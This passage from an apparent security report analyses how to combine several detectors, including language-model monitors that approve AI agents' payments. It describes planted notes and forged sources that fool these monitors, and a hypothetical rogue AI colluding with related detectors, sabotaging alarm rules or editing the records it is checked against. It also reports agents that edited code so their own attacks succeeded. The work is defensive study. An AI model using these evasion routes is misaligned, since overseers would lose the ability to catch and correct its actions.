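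One proposed remedy is to punish cheating without identifying the cheats. If someone transmits over a radio channel's licensed owner after the group has declared the channel busy, at least one member must have ignored the decision, and the group can impose a penalty or stop cooperating. Ending cooperation deters only attackers who want to keep using the channel. A company that checks payments or files has no equivalent sign of cheating, so it must investigate a sample of alarms to learn which detectors raise false ones.

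### Two directions of deception

An attacker who can make a detector raise false alarms can't necessarily make it miss threats. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) measured the two kinds of attack separately for detectors that check payments proposed by an AI agent. A payment goes through only if enough detectors approve it. A detector misses a threat when it is fooled into approving a fraudulent payment, and raises a false alarm when it is fooled into blocking a correct one.

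The study used four small language models with published weights: Meta's Llama 3.1, Mistral's Ministral 3, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and Google's Gemma 4. Each model served as three detectors, and each detector saw only one of three sources: the supplier's invoice e-mail, its entry in the company's accounting system or its own web portal. All twelve detectors also saw the user's request, the proposed payment and a free-text justification from the agent. An attacker could therefore reach all twelve through the justification, or four of them through a single source.

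Zanolini pre-registered the hypotheses and success criteria, fixing them before collecting data. A pilot with 2,200 test items produced 30,888 verdicts. It tested the standard theory, which uses a single list of the groups of detectors that can fail together, whether they miss fraud or block correct payments. Two groups on that list covered all twelve detectors, so under this theory no rule can both stop every fraud and let every correct payment through.

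But the list had two kinds of groups. Each group that approved frauds consisted of exactly the four detectors that read one source. The groups that blocked correct payments had eight to ten detectors, spread over all three sources. Only these large groups could cover all twelve detectors between them, and they were never fooled into approving frauds. Zanolini noticed this after seeing the data, so he pre-registered a second study to test it with new payments and new attacks. This confirmation study had 6,560 items and 111,752 verdicts.

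The pattern held in the confirmation study. On 99.9% of the 3,120 fraud items, all the detectors that wrongly approved read the same source. This is partly a result of the design, since text planted in one source could never reach the readers of another. The results for text planted in the justification are more informative, because every detector read it. In the pilot, such text produced one wrong approval in 4,320 verdicts. In the confirmation study, the attacker could see how close a detector was to approving for three of the four models. No text planted in the justification made the model it targeted approve more than 8.3% of the frauds used to develop that text.

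Blocking was much easier. All 38 notes placed in the justification and aimed at one or two of the models made Ministral's detectors reject at least half of the correct payments they were tested on. Seventeen of them did the same to Qwen's detectors, nine to Llama's and none to Gemma's, counting each model's three detectors together. When Zanolini hid the justification from the detectors, every note lost nearly all its effect.

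One likely reason for the difference is that a note supporting a fraudulent payment contradicts the account number or amount in the source, while a note against a correct payment only has to create doubt. Whatever the reason, an attacker could cause false alarms across the whole group but missed threats only one source at a time.

### A case with three detectors

An example with three detectors shows why the two directions matter. Suppose a language model checks payments against the invoice, and two fixed rule engines check them against the accounting record and the portal, comparing only account numbers and amounts. The attacker can either forge one source or plant one note. A note can make the language model block payments but has no effect on the rule engines.

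The 2-of-3 rule withstands both attacks. If a forged source makes one detector approve a fraudulent payment, the other two stop it. If a planted note or a forged source keeps one detector from approving a correct payment, the other two let it through.

Now suppose the company replaces the rule engine on the portal with a second language model, so that one planted note can make two detectors reject a payment. A correct payment with such a note gets one approval, from the rule engine that reads the accounting record. If the attacker forges that record on another day, a fraudulent payment gets the same single approval. The verdicts are identical, so any rule for combining them must treat the two payments alike, whatever its threshold or weights. Approving both lets the fraud through, while refusing both lets the attacker block any payment with a note. This problem arises even though the attacker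 never uses both attacks on the same payment. The company could send such payments to a person, but every planted note would then take up a reviewer's time.

Zanolini also gives a general condition for rules that count approvals. Suppose an attacker can fool up to a detectors only into approving and up to r only into blocking, and fully controls another b. To stop a fraud, the rule must require more than a + b approvals. To let a correct payment through, it can require at most n − r − b. Both are possible only if:

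n ≥ a + r + 2b + 1

A fully hostile detector counts twice because it can cause errors in both directions. If a and r are both zero, the condition becomes the earlier limit of 2h + 1. In the first three-detector case, a and r are both 1, so three detectors are enough. In the second, r is 2, so the company would need at least four.

### Counting sources instead of votes

Counting approvals worked badly for the twelve detectors in the study. A forged source can fool all four detectors that read it into approving, so a safe rule must require at least five approvals. But a note that makes eight detectors block leaves only four to approve a correct payment, so any rule strict enough to stop the forgery also lets the note block that payment.

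Zanolini's alternative is to pay only if the approving detectors have, between them, read at least two different sources. Two approvals are enough if one detector read the invoice and the other read the portal, but four approvals from detectors that read only the invoice are not. This rule needs no training data, and it stops any fraud that enters through a single source, however many detectors read that source.

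Zanolini tuned the other rules on half of the attacks and compared all of them on the other half:

| Rule | Correct payments blocked | Frauds let through |
|---|---|---|
| Every detector must approve (any-alarm) | 99.3% | 0.0% |
| Majority (7 of 12 must approve) | 57.1% | 0.0% |
| Best k-of-n (5 of 12 must approve) | 33.2% | 0.1% |
| Log-odds vote, weighted by accuracy | 7.4% | 0.1% |
| Approvals from two different sources | 0.9% | 0.1% |

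Most of the correct payments in this test were made under attack, so the rules would block far fewer correct payments in ordinary use. The gap between the last two rules (6.5 percentage points, 95% interval 3.3 to 9.8) met the pre-registered criterion. It also appeared when Zanolini divided the attacks in four other ways. When he tuned the rules without the attacks aimed at one of the models, the gap shrank to between 3.6 and 5.3 points, depending on which model's attacks he left out.

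The averages understate how badly the weighted vote can do against an attacker who knows the rule. Zanolini also simulated an attacker who chose the most damaging of the study's 84 kinds of attack for each rule. This attacker could block 60% of correct payments under the weighted vote and all of them under majority vote, but only 10% under the two-source rule. None of the three rules let a fraud through. Another attacker, a small language model, repeatedly rewrote the justification to try to change the final decision of the weighted vote or the two-source rule. It never succeeded, and its final versions changed no decisions in either direction on 40 new payments, though a stronger attacker might have done better.

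Under the two-source rule, a fraud can still get through if a forged source fools the detectors that read it and one detector on another source makes an ordinary mistake. A stricter rule removed this risk by requiring at least two approvals to remain after any one source's approvals are excluded. It let no frauds through but blocked 13.2% of correct payments. Zanolini had predicted that the stricter rule would block at most two percentage points more correct payments, which proved wrong.

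### The attack that defeated every rule

The confirmation study's central worst-case hypothesis also failed. It required that, under any blocking attack, detectors reading at least two different sources would still approve a correct payment. One note in the justification, developed against Gemma, made ten of the twelve detectors block the payment. The two that still approved it, one running on Qwen and one on Gemma, both read the invoice.

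This repeats the second three-detector case on a larger scale. Under the note, only two invoice readers approve a correct payment, and with a forged invoice the same two could approve a fraud, so no rule over these twelve detectors can handle both attacks. Zanolini reported this as a negative result, as he had committed in advance to do. Six other notes, built to break the condition by targeting two models at once, had failed. That makes it hard to predict from a model's developer or design which detectors a new note will affect.

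Adding a thirteenth detector, a fixed rule engine that compared the payment with the accounting record, solved the problem. Zanolini had pre-registered this larger group as a secondary test. Under the same note, the two invoice readers and the rule engine approved the payment, so the approvals came from two sources. In this group, the two-source rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments, compared with 5.8% for the best counting rule. The rule engine would have made little difference in a majority vote because the ten detectors that blocked the payment would still have been the majority.

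The repair works against the attacks in the study but would fail against a stronger attacker. If someone forged the accounting record and also made every language model block payments, nothing would approve a correct payment. To withstand an attacker who can forge up to b records and make every language model block, the company needs 2b + 1 rule engines on independent records, so that b + 1 still approve a correct payment. For one forged record, the company needs three rule engines.

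But a company with three such rule engines wouldn't need language models for this task, as Zanolini concedes. Language models are useful where a rule engine has no field to compare, as with an e-mail, a contract clause or a change to a program. In those cases, there may also be no second record to check against.

### Results with larger models

Zanolini repeated a sample of the pilot on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with each model reading the three sources separately. He did not pre-register these tests. Forged sources again fooled the models that read them, but text placed in the justification fooled none of the models into wrongly approving or blocking a payment. Text planted in a source worked once, making Argon block a correct payment.

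With these models, counting sources had no advantage over counting approvals. For the three detectors run on Argon, the 2-of-3 rule and the two-source rule both let through no frauds and blocked no correct payments in the held-out half of the test. The two rules are the same when each detector reads a different source, because two approvals then always come from two sources. Requiring every detector to approve blocked 32% of correct payments, because one forged source was enough to make the detector reading it reject the payment.

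Counting sources helps most when notes can make some detectors, but not others, block correct payments. If notes can affect all of them, no rule helps. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model than the four in the main study, rejected 45% of the correct payments that had a note in the justification. When all three detectors ran on this model, even the best safe rule blocked about a third of correct payments. Resistance to planted notes therefore doesn't simply increase with a model's size, and a company would have to test for it.

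These attacks had been developed against the small models. Zanolini also had other models write attacks aimed specifically at Opus. DeepSeek-V3.2's attacks never fooled Opus in 640 verdicts. A smaller model's attacks caused no wrong approvals but made Opus block 11 of 320 correct payments. In all 11 cases, the invoice e-mail contained the same stray line, which gave no instruction but which Opus took as a sign of tampering. In a follow-up test, Opus rejected 30% of correct payments with this line and none with a neutral line. Astra, Argon and DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected none in either case.

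Such caution gives an attacker another way to cause false alarms, since evidence only has to look altered. The two-source rule limits the damage. Suppose a rule engine approves a payment and two language models read sources that look tampered with. If each model independently rejects 30% of correct payments, the two-source rule still lets 91% of them through, because only one of the models has to approve. If all three systems must approve, only 49% go through.

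### How far the payment results apply

The study is a preprint by one independent researcher, and all the payments and suppliers in it were fictional. Each payment was either right or wrong according to records that the detectors could check. Many security decisions, such as whether a program's permissions are excessive, are less clear, and honest detectors may disagree about them.

The detectors' instructions may also have helped. After a trial on payments not under attack, Zanolini told the detectors to compare the payment with the source field by field. He thinks this may be why text in the justification almost never led the small models to approve a fraud. He also cites preprints from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which persuasive text did make detectors approve harmful actions by coding agents. If text in a shared channel can do that, missed threats will no longer be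 confined to one source, and the two-source rule will lose its guarantee.

None of the rules can catch a payment that matches every record but should never have been requested, for example because someone deceived the employee who ordered it. A better attacker may also succeed with an attack that never worked in the study.

### Sources that only look independent

The two-source rule also fails if two sources depend on a third. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes counting the smallest number of underlying faults that could affect enough reviewers to get an action approved. If approval requires three of five reviewers and three of the five rely on the same data feed, that number is one, even if the reviewers run on different models. The count can also depend on how far back someone traces the sources, since two reviewers may query different services that both draw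 on one database.

Adding reviewers without raising the number of required approvals can't increase this count, since any group that could approve an action before still can. He and Yu support their argument with proofs and simulations, not with tests on language models. They also consider only wrongful approvals, so their measure doesn't show how easily an attacker could block correct actions.

*Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar count to the facts behind a payment. It counts how many separate organisations or systems an attacker would have to corrupt to remove all the evidence for a fact. A national sanctions list that copies an entry from the United Nations adds nothing to the count, because corrupting the United Nations entry removes both. If the attacker can corrupt k independent sources, the company needs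 at least 2k + 1 sources in total to establish the correct value. Fewer are enough to avoid acting on a wrong value if the company refuses the payment whenever the sources disagree. For example, if one source is corrupt, two sources in total allow a safe refusal, and three allow the payment to go ahead.

In the tests, an attacker planted text in one of five documents. Four of the five language models followed the planted text whenever they read that document. When those four read all the documents together, they made the fraudulent payment in 72% to 100% of attacks. When each model read the documents one at a time and the software required at least four of the five readings to agree, no fraudulent payments went through. Each model faced only 54 attacks, so this result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 5%. Because the same model read all five documents, an error in how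 it reads could also affect all five readings at once.

Pandey and colleagues found few independent sources in two datasets. The first covered 70,966 people, companies and other entities on sanctions lists. About three-quarters of the entries relied on a single authority. About 15% had three or more, but the share with three independent sources may be lower, because some authorities rely on the same underlying information. The second covered 450 packages from npm, a registry of JavaScript software. For 16% of the packages, three separate records seemed to confirm where the code came from. But no package had three independent sources, because two of the three records depended on GitHub, the site that hosts the code, and someone who took over a project's GitHub repository could forge both.

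For much real evidence, a system must therefore either refuse when two sources disagree or trust one source that the attacker supposedly can't reach. Pandey and colleagues take the second approach for bank account numbers, which their system checks against a list of approved accounts and the bank's own records. The protection depends on keeping attackers out of those records.

### If the adversary is a capable AI

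These experiments used planted text and forged records. A rogue AI related to some of the detectors could have other options, but no study described here has tested this case, so what follows is reasoning rather than experimental results.

In the payment study, detectors that shared a source tended to fail together, while sharing a model made almost no difference. That might change if the attacker ran on the same model as some of the detectors. The attacker could test messages on copies of itself and might find one that made those detectors approve a harmful action. If those detectors shared the attacker's aims, they might approve without any message, and each would count as fully hostile. Wrongful approvals would then cluster by model family as well as by source.

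Suppose nine detectors come from three families, and each family has one detector reading each of three sources. An adversary that controls one family and forges one source determines five of the nine verdicts. Majority vote then fails, and Zanolini proves that every weighted vote fails too. A rule can still work if it blocks an action whenever one family and one source could together account for all the approvals. The four unaffected detectors come from two families and two sources, so their approvals are enough for a harmless action to go ahead. When Zanolini applied such a rule to the twelve small detectors, it let no frauds through but blocked 20.6% of correct payments, compared with 0.9% for the two-source rule.

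A rogue AI agent might also be able to edit the records that the detectors check. If it can edit the accounting system and send e-mail, it could supply two matching sources by itself. Checking those sources protects against the agent only if it can't alter them, either directly or through someone who trusts it. A rule engine that reads a record the agent can't alter is immune to persuasion and has no aims it could share with the agent, but it can check only actions that leave a record.

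The any-alarm rule lets one honest detector stop the rogue AI, but it is also the easiest rule to sabotage. A detector that sided with the rogue AI could raise alarms about harmless actions until people either removed it or required a second alarm before stopping anything. If they required a second alarm, the detector could then stay silent when the rogue AI acted, and an alarm from one honest detector would no longer be enough to stop it.

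## The work of running many dissimilar systems

A combination rule needs verdicts on the same item, on one scale and at the same moment. Detectors from different companies don't produce verdicts this way, so someone has to build and maintain software between the detectors and the rule. Choices made in that software can change the group's error rates as much as the rule does.

### Giving each detector input it can read

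A signature scanner needs a file, a rule engine needs fields such as an account number, and a language model needs text that fits in its context window, the limited amount it can process at once. The software must therefore convert each event into several forms, and each conversion can lose the evidence of an attack. If the software cuts off the end of a long file to fit a language model, the model never receives any hostile instructions there but still returns "no alarm" for the whole file.

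The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare ran into this limit when it used language models to search its own code for security flaws. *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) explains that the company keeps each model below 25% of its context window, because the models start to hallucinate as the window fills up. Giving a model every file always exceeded that limit. The models can also request tools or configuration files they lack, and they have made 25,472 such requests across 128 code repositories, about 200 per repository.

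Some of the information a detector needs isn't in the item it examines. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview rated a flaw in the program Temporal Server as critical. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), the program's maintainers rated it low, because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. That requirement isn't easy to see from the source code alone.

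Preparing the input can matter more than choosing the model. In SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, Drew Dennison, co-founder of the security company Semgrep, says the biggest differences in Semgrep's tests were between a model with a bare prompt and a model inside software that directed it to the right code. Two detectors may therefore disagree only because one received better input.

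### Putting unlike outputs on one scale

Suppose that each of the company's three original detectors returns one of three words:

| Output | Share of threats | Share of harmless events |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 60% | 0.1% |
| Suspicious | 30% | 0.9% |
| Clean | 10% | 99% |

The same three detectors under the same 2-of-3 rule give different results depending on which verdicts count as alarms. If "suspicious" counts, each detector misses 10% of threats and raises false alarms on 1% of harmless events, as in the earlier examples, and the group misses 2.8 threats and raises 298 false alarms a day. If only "malicious" counts, each detector misses 40% of threats and raises false alarms on 0.1% of harmless events, and the group misses 35 threats and raises 3 false alarms a day. If the company applies the "malicious"-only setting to just one of the three, perhaps because a different engineer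 connected it, the group misses 8.2 threats and raises 120 false alarms a day.

The choice would matter just as much on ClawHub, where counting the arbiter's "suspicious" verdicts as alarms would produce about 125 times as many alarms.

A weighted rule can give each of the three words its own score, the logarithm of how many times as common the word is among threats as among harmless events. Here "malicious" adds 6.40, "suspicious" adds 3.51 and "clean" subtracts 2.29. Treating both warnings as a single alarm would score each at 4.50, which is too low for "malicious" and too high for "suspicious". However, separate scores require the company to have labelled examples of every possible output from every detector.

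The same verdict can also mean different things from different detectors. The Decoder describes a test in which every model flagged code from the FreeBSD operating system that contained a known flaw. Three of the models also flagged the corrected version in every run. Those three had a detection rate and a false-alarm rate of 1 on this code, so their alarms should add ln(1/1), which is zero, to the combined score.

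Severity ratings are also hard to translate. Help Net Security compares Mythos Preview's ratings of 27 flaws with the ratings that outside scorers and maintainers later gave them. Fourteen differed, and in 13 of those the model's rating was too high. Only one of the eight flaws it had rated critical kept that rating. A company could correct for this by treating the model's "critical" as a lower rating, but 27 flaws are a small sample to base a correction on, and the next version of the model may make the correction obsolete.

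When a detector returns a paragraph of text, another program or model has to turn it into a verdict, and that translator makes its own mistakes. If it misreads 2% of alarms as "no alarm", a detector that misses 10% of threats will in effect miss 11.8%. If one translator reads every detector's output, its mistakes can cause shared errors even among detectors whose own errors are independent.

### Merging duplicates

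Each detector that searches a whole program for flaws returns a list of reports rather than a single verdict. The software that combines these lists has to match reports of the same flaw before it can count votes.

Cloudflare's system held 13,841 reports, which form about 96 million possible pairs. Ordinary code first picks out reports that share files, functions or rare words, so a language model doesn't have to compare every pair. The model then checks whether a single fix would close several of these reports. This process removed 5,442 reports, or 39%, as duplicates.

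Mistakes in merging can change the outcome of a vote. If the software fails to match two descriptions of the same flaw, each description has only one vote and the 2-of-3 rule rejects both. If it merges two different flaws, their votes are counted together, and engineers may fix only one flaw but close both reports.

### Three models and one set of code

In November 2026 the software security company Echo published a comparison that depends heavily on this kind of merging. Its press release, which IT Business Net ran as *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026), also promotes Echo Frontier, a product that uses several models to look for flaws. Echo therefore has a commercial interest in showing that one model isn't enough.

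Echo had Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 search the same three open-source projects for flaws, using the same software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three AI Models Agree on Just One of 121 Potential Code Flaws* reports that the models produced 446 initial findings, which a clean-up cut to 152, covering 121 distinct potential issues. Of these issues, 100 were each found by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three.

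A 2-of-3 rule would have kept only 21 of the 121. It would have discarded six issues in one library that only GLM-5.3 had found and that passed Echo's validation. Even among the eight initial findings that all three models had flagged, only one survived the clean-up. According to Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, the clean-up removed false positives, flaws that an attacker couldn't reach and documented behaviour.

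It is less clear whether the small overlap comes from differences between the models, because each model examined each project only once. Suppose there were 287 issues to find and each model found a random sixth of them. On average, 100 issues would turn up once, 20 twice and one three times, which are the counts Echo reported. Three runs of one model could produce the same pattern if each run independently found a random sixth. Echo would have needed to run each model more than once to tell the two explanations apart.

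Other tests suggest that both play a part. Snyk, which sells a conventional code scanner, found that nearly half of the reports made only by language models appeared in just one of five identical scans. Cloudflare says a single run of its first tool found only about half the bugs that several runs found together. But some differences between models are stable. Vidoc Security found that Claude Opus 4.6 detected a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system in all three of its runs, while GPT-5.4 missed it in all three.

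The models also disagreed about how serious an issue was. GLM-5.3 rated one critical, Mythos rated it high, GPT-5.6 Sol considered it documented behaviour, and Echo's validation rated it low. Echo tried to exploit each of the 55 issues that the models had rated high or critical. *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* (Smith, 2026) reports, from an interview with Echo, that 31 kept a severe rating, 11 worked but did less damage than claimed, and 13 did not work at all. GLM-5.3 wrote the exploits, so one of the three models being compared helped test the findings of all three. Echo didn't test the findings rated medium or low.

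### Cloudflare's two models

Cloudflare uses one model to search for flaws and a different one to judge which of those findings matter in its live systems. The company argues that the second model will test the first one's assumptions because it was trained differently. Cloudflare also wants to be able to replace either model without rebuilding everything else.

The route from a suspicion to a repair has several steps:

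1. The first model maps the code, and agents running on it hunt for particular kinds of flaw. Each must name the attacker and the protection that the attack would break.
2. Ordinary code checks that the files in a report exist, and a separate agent, which can't file findings of its own, tries to disprove the report. A confirmed finding needs a working test on the unmodified code, because agents sometimes edited the code to make their own attacks succeed.
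3. The second model merges duplicates and consults documentation and configuration records to decide whether an attacker could reach the flaw.
4. An agent drafts a repair and tests it, and a person reviews the change before it goes in.

The first model produced 20,799 raw candidates, and Cloudflare says about 12,057 remained after the second step. Findings from another search tool brought the total to 13,841. After removing 5,442 duplicates and 1,154 reports that were low-risk or concerned the wrong repository, Cloudflare had 7,245 findings left for its engineers.

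Much of this filtering didn't depend on having two different models. The second step appears to run on the same model that found the flaws, and duplicates would need merging with any model. The second model's judgement of relevance accounts for at most the 1,154 reports. Cloudflare gives no comparison with a version that used one model throughout, so its figures don't show how much changing models contributed.

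They don't show how many real flaws the filters threw away either. A finding has to pass every stage, so a mistaken rejection at any stage discards it. Cloudflare doesn't claim a missed-threat rate, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in its code.

Cloudflare took about six weeks to go from its first tool to a system that covered 128 repositories. Engineers gave the search agents the option of calling a different kind of detector, the conventional code analyser Semgrep, but the agents never called it in a month of runs. Cloudflare now sells a related service, which gives it an interest in describing the design favourably.

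### Delay

Running detectors in parallel takes as long as the slowest one, while running them in series takes the sum of their times. In Echo's test, GPT-5.6 Sol needed about 24 minutes, GLM-5.3 about 174 and Mythos about 198. Together, the three would take about 198 minutes in parallel and about 396 in series.

The combination rule determines how much of that time a harmless event waits. Under the any-alarm rule, the software can block an event at the first alarm, but it can't approve one until every detector has reported. Under the 2-of-3 rule, it can approve an event as soon as two detectors report no alarm, and under the unanimity rule, as soon as one does. Nearly all events are harmless, so the any-alarm rule is usually the slowest of the three.

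Delays also become more common when a system must wait for every detector. If each of five independent detectors answers within a second 99% of the time, all five do so only 95% of the time. A one-second limit would therefore leave about one event in twenty with at least one verdict missing.

### Missing verdicts

Outages combine in the same way. If each of five detectors is up 99.5% of the time and their outages are independent, all five are up together about 97.5% of the time (0.995⁵). A single detector would be down for about two days a year, while a group that needs all five verdicts would be down for about nine. If the group needs only three verdicts, it would have too few for about one event in a million. That advantage disappears if all five detectors run in one data centre and fail together.

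Some outages last much longer than a server failure. SC Media reports that the US government tried to restrict access to the latest versions of Mythos with an export-control directive, which it has since lifted. A company that depends on one model needs a replacement it has already tested.

The software must first detect that a verdict is missing. Cloudflare found that a temporary error at a model provider sometimes arrived as ordinary text in a response marked as successful, so a failed search looked like one that had found nothing. It now checks the text of each response and repeats any search that reports no findings. A search that runs without error may still not have covered the item. One of the flaws in Echo's test could crash a server, and only Mythos found it. Echo told Smith that GLM-5.3 had never opened that part of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol had read it but looked for a different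 kind of attack.

Once the software knows that a verdict is missing, it can block the event or treat the gap as "no alarm". The table compares the two choices for the company's three detectors under the any-alarm rule, if each is up 99.5% of the time:

| Policy | Threats missed per day | Harmless events stopped per day |
|---|---|---|
| No verdicts ever missing | 0.10 | 29,698 |
| Treat a missing verdict as "no alarm" | 0.11 | 29,551 |
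| Block if any verdict is missing | 0.10 | 44,178 |

Blocking events when a detector is offline stops about 14,600 more harmless events a day than letting them through, and catches one more threat roughly every two months. Letting events through looks much better only because these outages are random and the other detectors usually catch the threat. An attacker who can take one detector offline at will multiplies the missed threats by ten, and one who can take all three offline gets everything through. If a payment can wait, the company might hold it and try the detector again, which delays the payment but doesn't let an attacker exploit the outage.

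A weighted rule should add zero for a missing verdict, provided that the outage is unrelated to whether the event is a threat. In the earlier example with one strong detector, A, and two weak ones, alarms from B and C give a score of 5.28 when A is offline. If the software instead treats A as having examined the event and raised no alarm, the score falls to 2.28.

### Retuning after every update

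A new version of a detector can change its error rates, the wording of its output and the errors it shares with the others. Cloudflare warns that providers may change a model's settings without giving it a new version number. The route that requests take to a model can also affect its results. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that the security firm A Security settled on one provider for a model after runs through another provider had relied heavily on fallback routes. The company running the detectors therefore has to test them on a schedule as well as after announced updates.

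The number of tests grows faster than the number of detectors. If each of five detectors changes every two months, the company has 30 updates a year. After each update, it has to remeasure how the changed detector's errors overlap with those of the other four, which adds up to 120 pairwise comparisons a year. With ten detectors, there are 60 updates and 540 comparisons.

Small tests can't reliably show whether an update has made a detector worse. Suppose an update raises a detector's missed-threat rate from 10% to 15%. On a set of 100 known threats it would miss about 15, but an unchanged detector would miss at least 15 about 7% of the time. With 1,000 threats the difference would be unmistakable, though few companies have that many fresh examples.

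Updating one stage also changes what the next stage receives. When Cloudflare gave its search agents better background on the code, the share of findings rejected at the first validation fell from 40% to 11%. A validator tuned on the earlier findings, many more of which were bad, may be too strict for the new ones.

### Whether more tools make defenders slower

This work takes time that security staff could spend fixing problems, so adding tools could plausibly make an organisation slower or less safe. The evidence for this is weak. IBM and Palo Alto Networks published figures on tool counts in 2025, but both companies sell platforms meant to replace many separate tools. Even if organisations with more tools do respond more slowly, that wouldn't show that the tools are the cause. Large organisations have more to defend and buy more tools, and an organisation may buy several just after a breach.

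In Echo's survey of more than 80 senior US security leaders, which Help Net Security reports, 37% said their biggest obstacle in securing their software supply chain was detecting more flaws than they could fix, and 11% said they would invest next in more detection. Echo sells help with fixing flaws, and opinions about obstacles don't measure safety. Another detector would do little for flaws that are already known, and Echo says in Ynetnews' *AI finds vulnerabilities faster* that about 40% of known flaws with a fix stay open for more than six months.

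Anthropic's search of 281 open-source projects with Mythos Preview gives firmer evidence of the bottleneck. The model produced 23,019 candidate flaws, and by 22 May 2026 outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and the projects had adopted 97 fixes. A second model might have found thousands more, but the same reviewers and maintainers wouldn't have produced many more fixes unless it helped them choose better candidates. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that security vendors got the best results when experienced researchers checked the models' findings.

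This supports the conclusion that more detection helps little when the review queue is already full. It does not show that more tools make organisations less safe in general. A company with spare reviewers, or with a rule engine that settles cases without them, might benefit from the same extra detector.

### Who answers for the decision

When three detectors under a 2-of-3 rule all vote to block a supplier's payment that turns out to be correct, the supplier will want to know who made the mistake. Each detector's maker can point out that its verdict alone would not have blocked the payment, and that the other two would have blocked it anyway. The company that runs the group is the natural one to answer for the mistake, since it chose the detectors, the threshold and the meaning of "suspicious". How much it can recover from the makers will depend on its contracts and on the law where it operates.

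Requiring a person's final approval makes an identifiable person responsible for the decision. Cloudflare requires someone to review every repair before it goes in, partly to leave a record for compliance. But that record shows only that someone approved the change. A person who approves a panel's recommendations as readily as Claude Code's users approve permission prompts is responsible for the result but does little to catch mistakes.

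Decisions are harder to explain because detectors can flag the same item for unrelated reasons. One might flag a payment because of its account number and another because of the tone of the e-mail that requested it. A supplier who is told only that two of three detectors flagged the payment doesn't know what to correct. A more useful explanation would list the reason for each flag and whether the payment would have gone through without that flag.

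To reconstruct a decision a year later, an auditor needs each detector's version, the exact input it received, its original output and how the system translated that output into a verdict. The auditor also needs the weights and thresholds in force that day and the reason for any missing verdict. The company has to save these records when it makes the decision, because running the models again may not reproduce the outputs. A provider may have changed or withdrawn a model, and a language model can answer the same input differently. With three detectors and a million events a day, the company has to save three million outputs daily.

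## New ways in for an attacker

Records that let an auditor reconstruct a decision would also be useful to a thief, because they contain copies of the payments, files and messages that the company examined. An attacker who wants those copies, or wants to get a threat through, can try to break into a detector instead of fooling it. Security software is an attractive target because it has to open hostile files and read hostile text, often has more control over a computer than the programs it watches, and sees data that few other programs see.

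The four main points of entry are a detector's own software, the credentials and data it can reach, the suppliers who build and update it, and the component that collects the verdicts. Each new detector adds the first three, while all the detectors share the collector.

### How risk grows with the number of detectors

Suppose attackers have a 2% chance of compromising any given detector in a year, and that one compromise doesn't make another more likely. The 2% is only an illustration. All five detectors in a group then escape with probability 0.98⁵, or 90.4%, so:

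chance of at least one compromise = 1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

The harm depends on what a compromised detector can do. If it can only return a verdict, the combination rule limits the damage, and under a majority vote an attacker needs three of the five to dictate every decision:

| Detectors | Attackers compromise at least one | Attackers compromise a majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 0.12% |
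| 5 | 9.6% | 0.008% |

These figures include compromises at any time in the year. The chance that attackers control a majority of the systems at once is lower if the company finds and repairs some of the compromised ones.

An attacker who gains administrator rights through one detector can bypass the vote by switching off the other detectors or carrying out the blocked action themselves. Going from one detector to five therefore multiplies the risk by almost five if each has administrator rights over the same system, but cuts it by a factor of about 260 if the detectors can only vote.

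A combination rule can't prevent leaks either. If five detectors receive a full copy of every message, an attacker who compromises any of them can read the messages and, if that detector has a network connection, send them elsewhere. The company can limit this by cutting off connections the detectors don't need and giving them less data. Chrome's User Alignment Critic, for example, receives only the metadata of an action. But if a language model runs on its developer's servers, the company has to send the data there, so each additional developer is another organisation that could leak it.

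### Files that attack the scanner

Antivirus engines have to process files that an attacker may have built to exploit flaws in them. Ormandy (2016), of Google's security research team Project Zero, described several such flaws in Symantec's engine. One involved packers, tools that compress a program and change how it looks to a scanner. Symantec's engine unpacked these programs before examining them. For one type of packer, it set aside memory according to one size stated in the file but copied in data according to another. If the second size was larger, the data spilled into neighbouring memory, which could let the attacker take control.

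On Windows this code ran in the kernel, the part of the operating system that controls the rest of the computer. The engine also scanned files as they arrived, so an attacker only had to e-mail a file to the victim, who didn't need to open it. Such an attack could have spread from machine to machine without any action by users.

Symantec used the same core engine in all its products, including those it sold under the Norton name. A company that ran one Symantec product on its computers and another on its mail server would have had the same flaws in both. Parts of the engine came from open-source libraries that Symantec hadn't updated for at least seven years. Ormandy also pointed to similar problems at Comodo, ESET, Kaspersky and FireEye, so buying from a different company wouldn't necessarily have avoided them.

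Such flaws still occur. In May 2026, Microsoft disclosed one in the engine of its Defender antivirus that could let an attacker run code when Defender scanned a malicious file already in quarantine. The attack was difficult because a user had to take several steps first, and Microsoft knew of no one who had used it. On 14 July, Microsoft (2026) published a record of another flaw that could let attackers run code through the same engine, and a second Microsoft record from that day lists one more.

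When several engines open the same file, an attacker needs to exploit a flaw in only one of them. The attack can happen before any engine returns a verdict, so the combination rule can't stop it. The usual defence is isolation, also called sandboxing, which means running each engine in a confined process that can't change other files or open network connections. An attacker who takes over that process can still make it return a wrong verdict, but needs another flaw to escape it.

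Language models have a similar weakness. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) traces prompt injection to the lack of separation between instructions and data. Ordinary software can mark part of a computer's memory as data so that the processor won't run it as a program. A language model has no such barrier, because it bases its next step on everything it has read, including the suspicious text.

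*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) recommends a form of isolation for this case, in which a model without tools reads the untrusted text and a second model has tools but never reads that text. Even if the text deceives the first model, that model can't run a command or send an e-mail by itself.

### Trivy and LiteLLM

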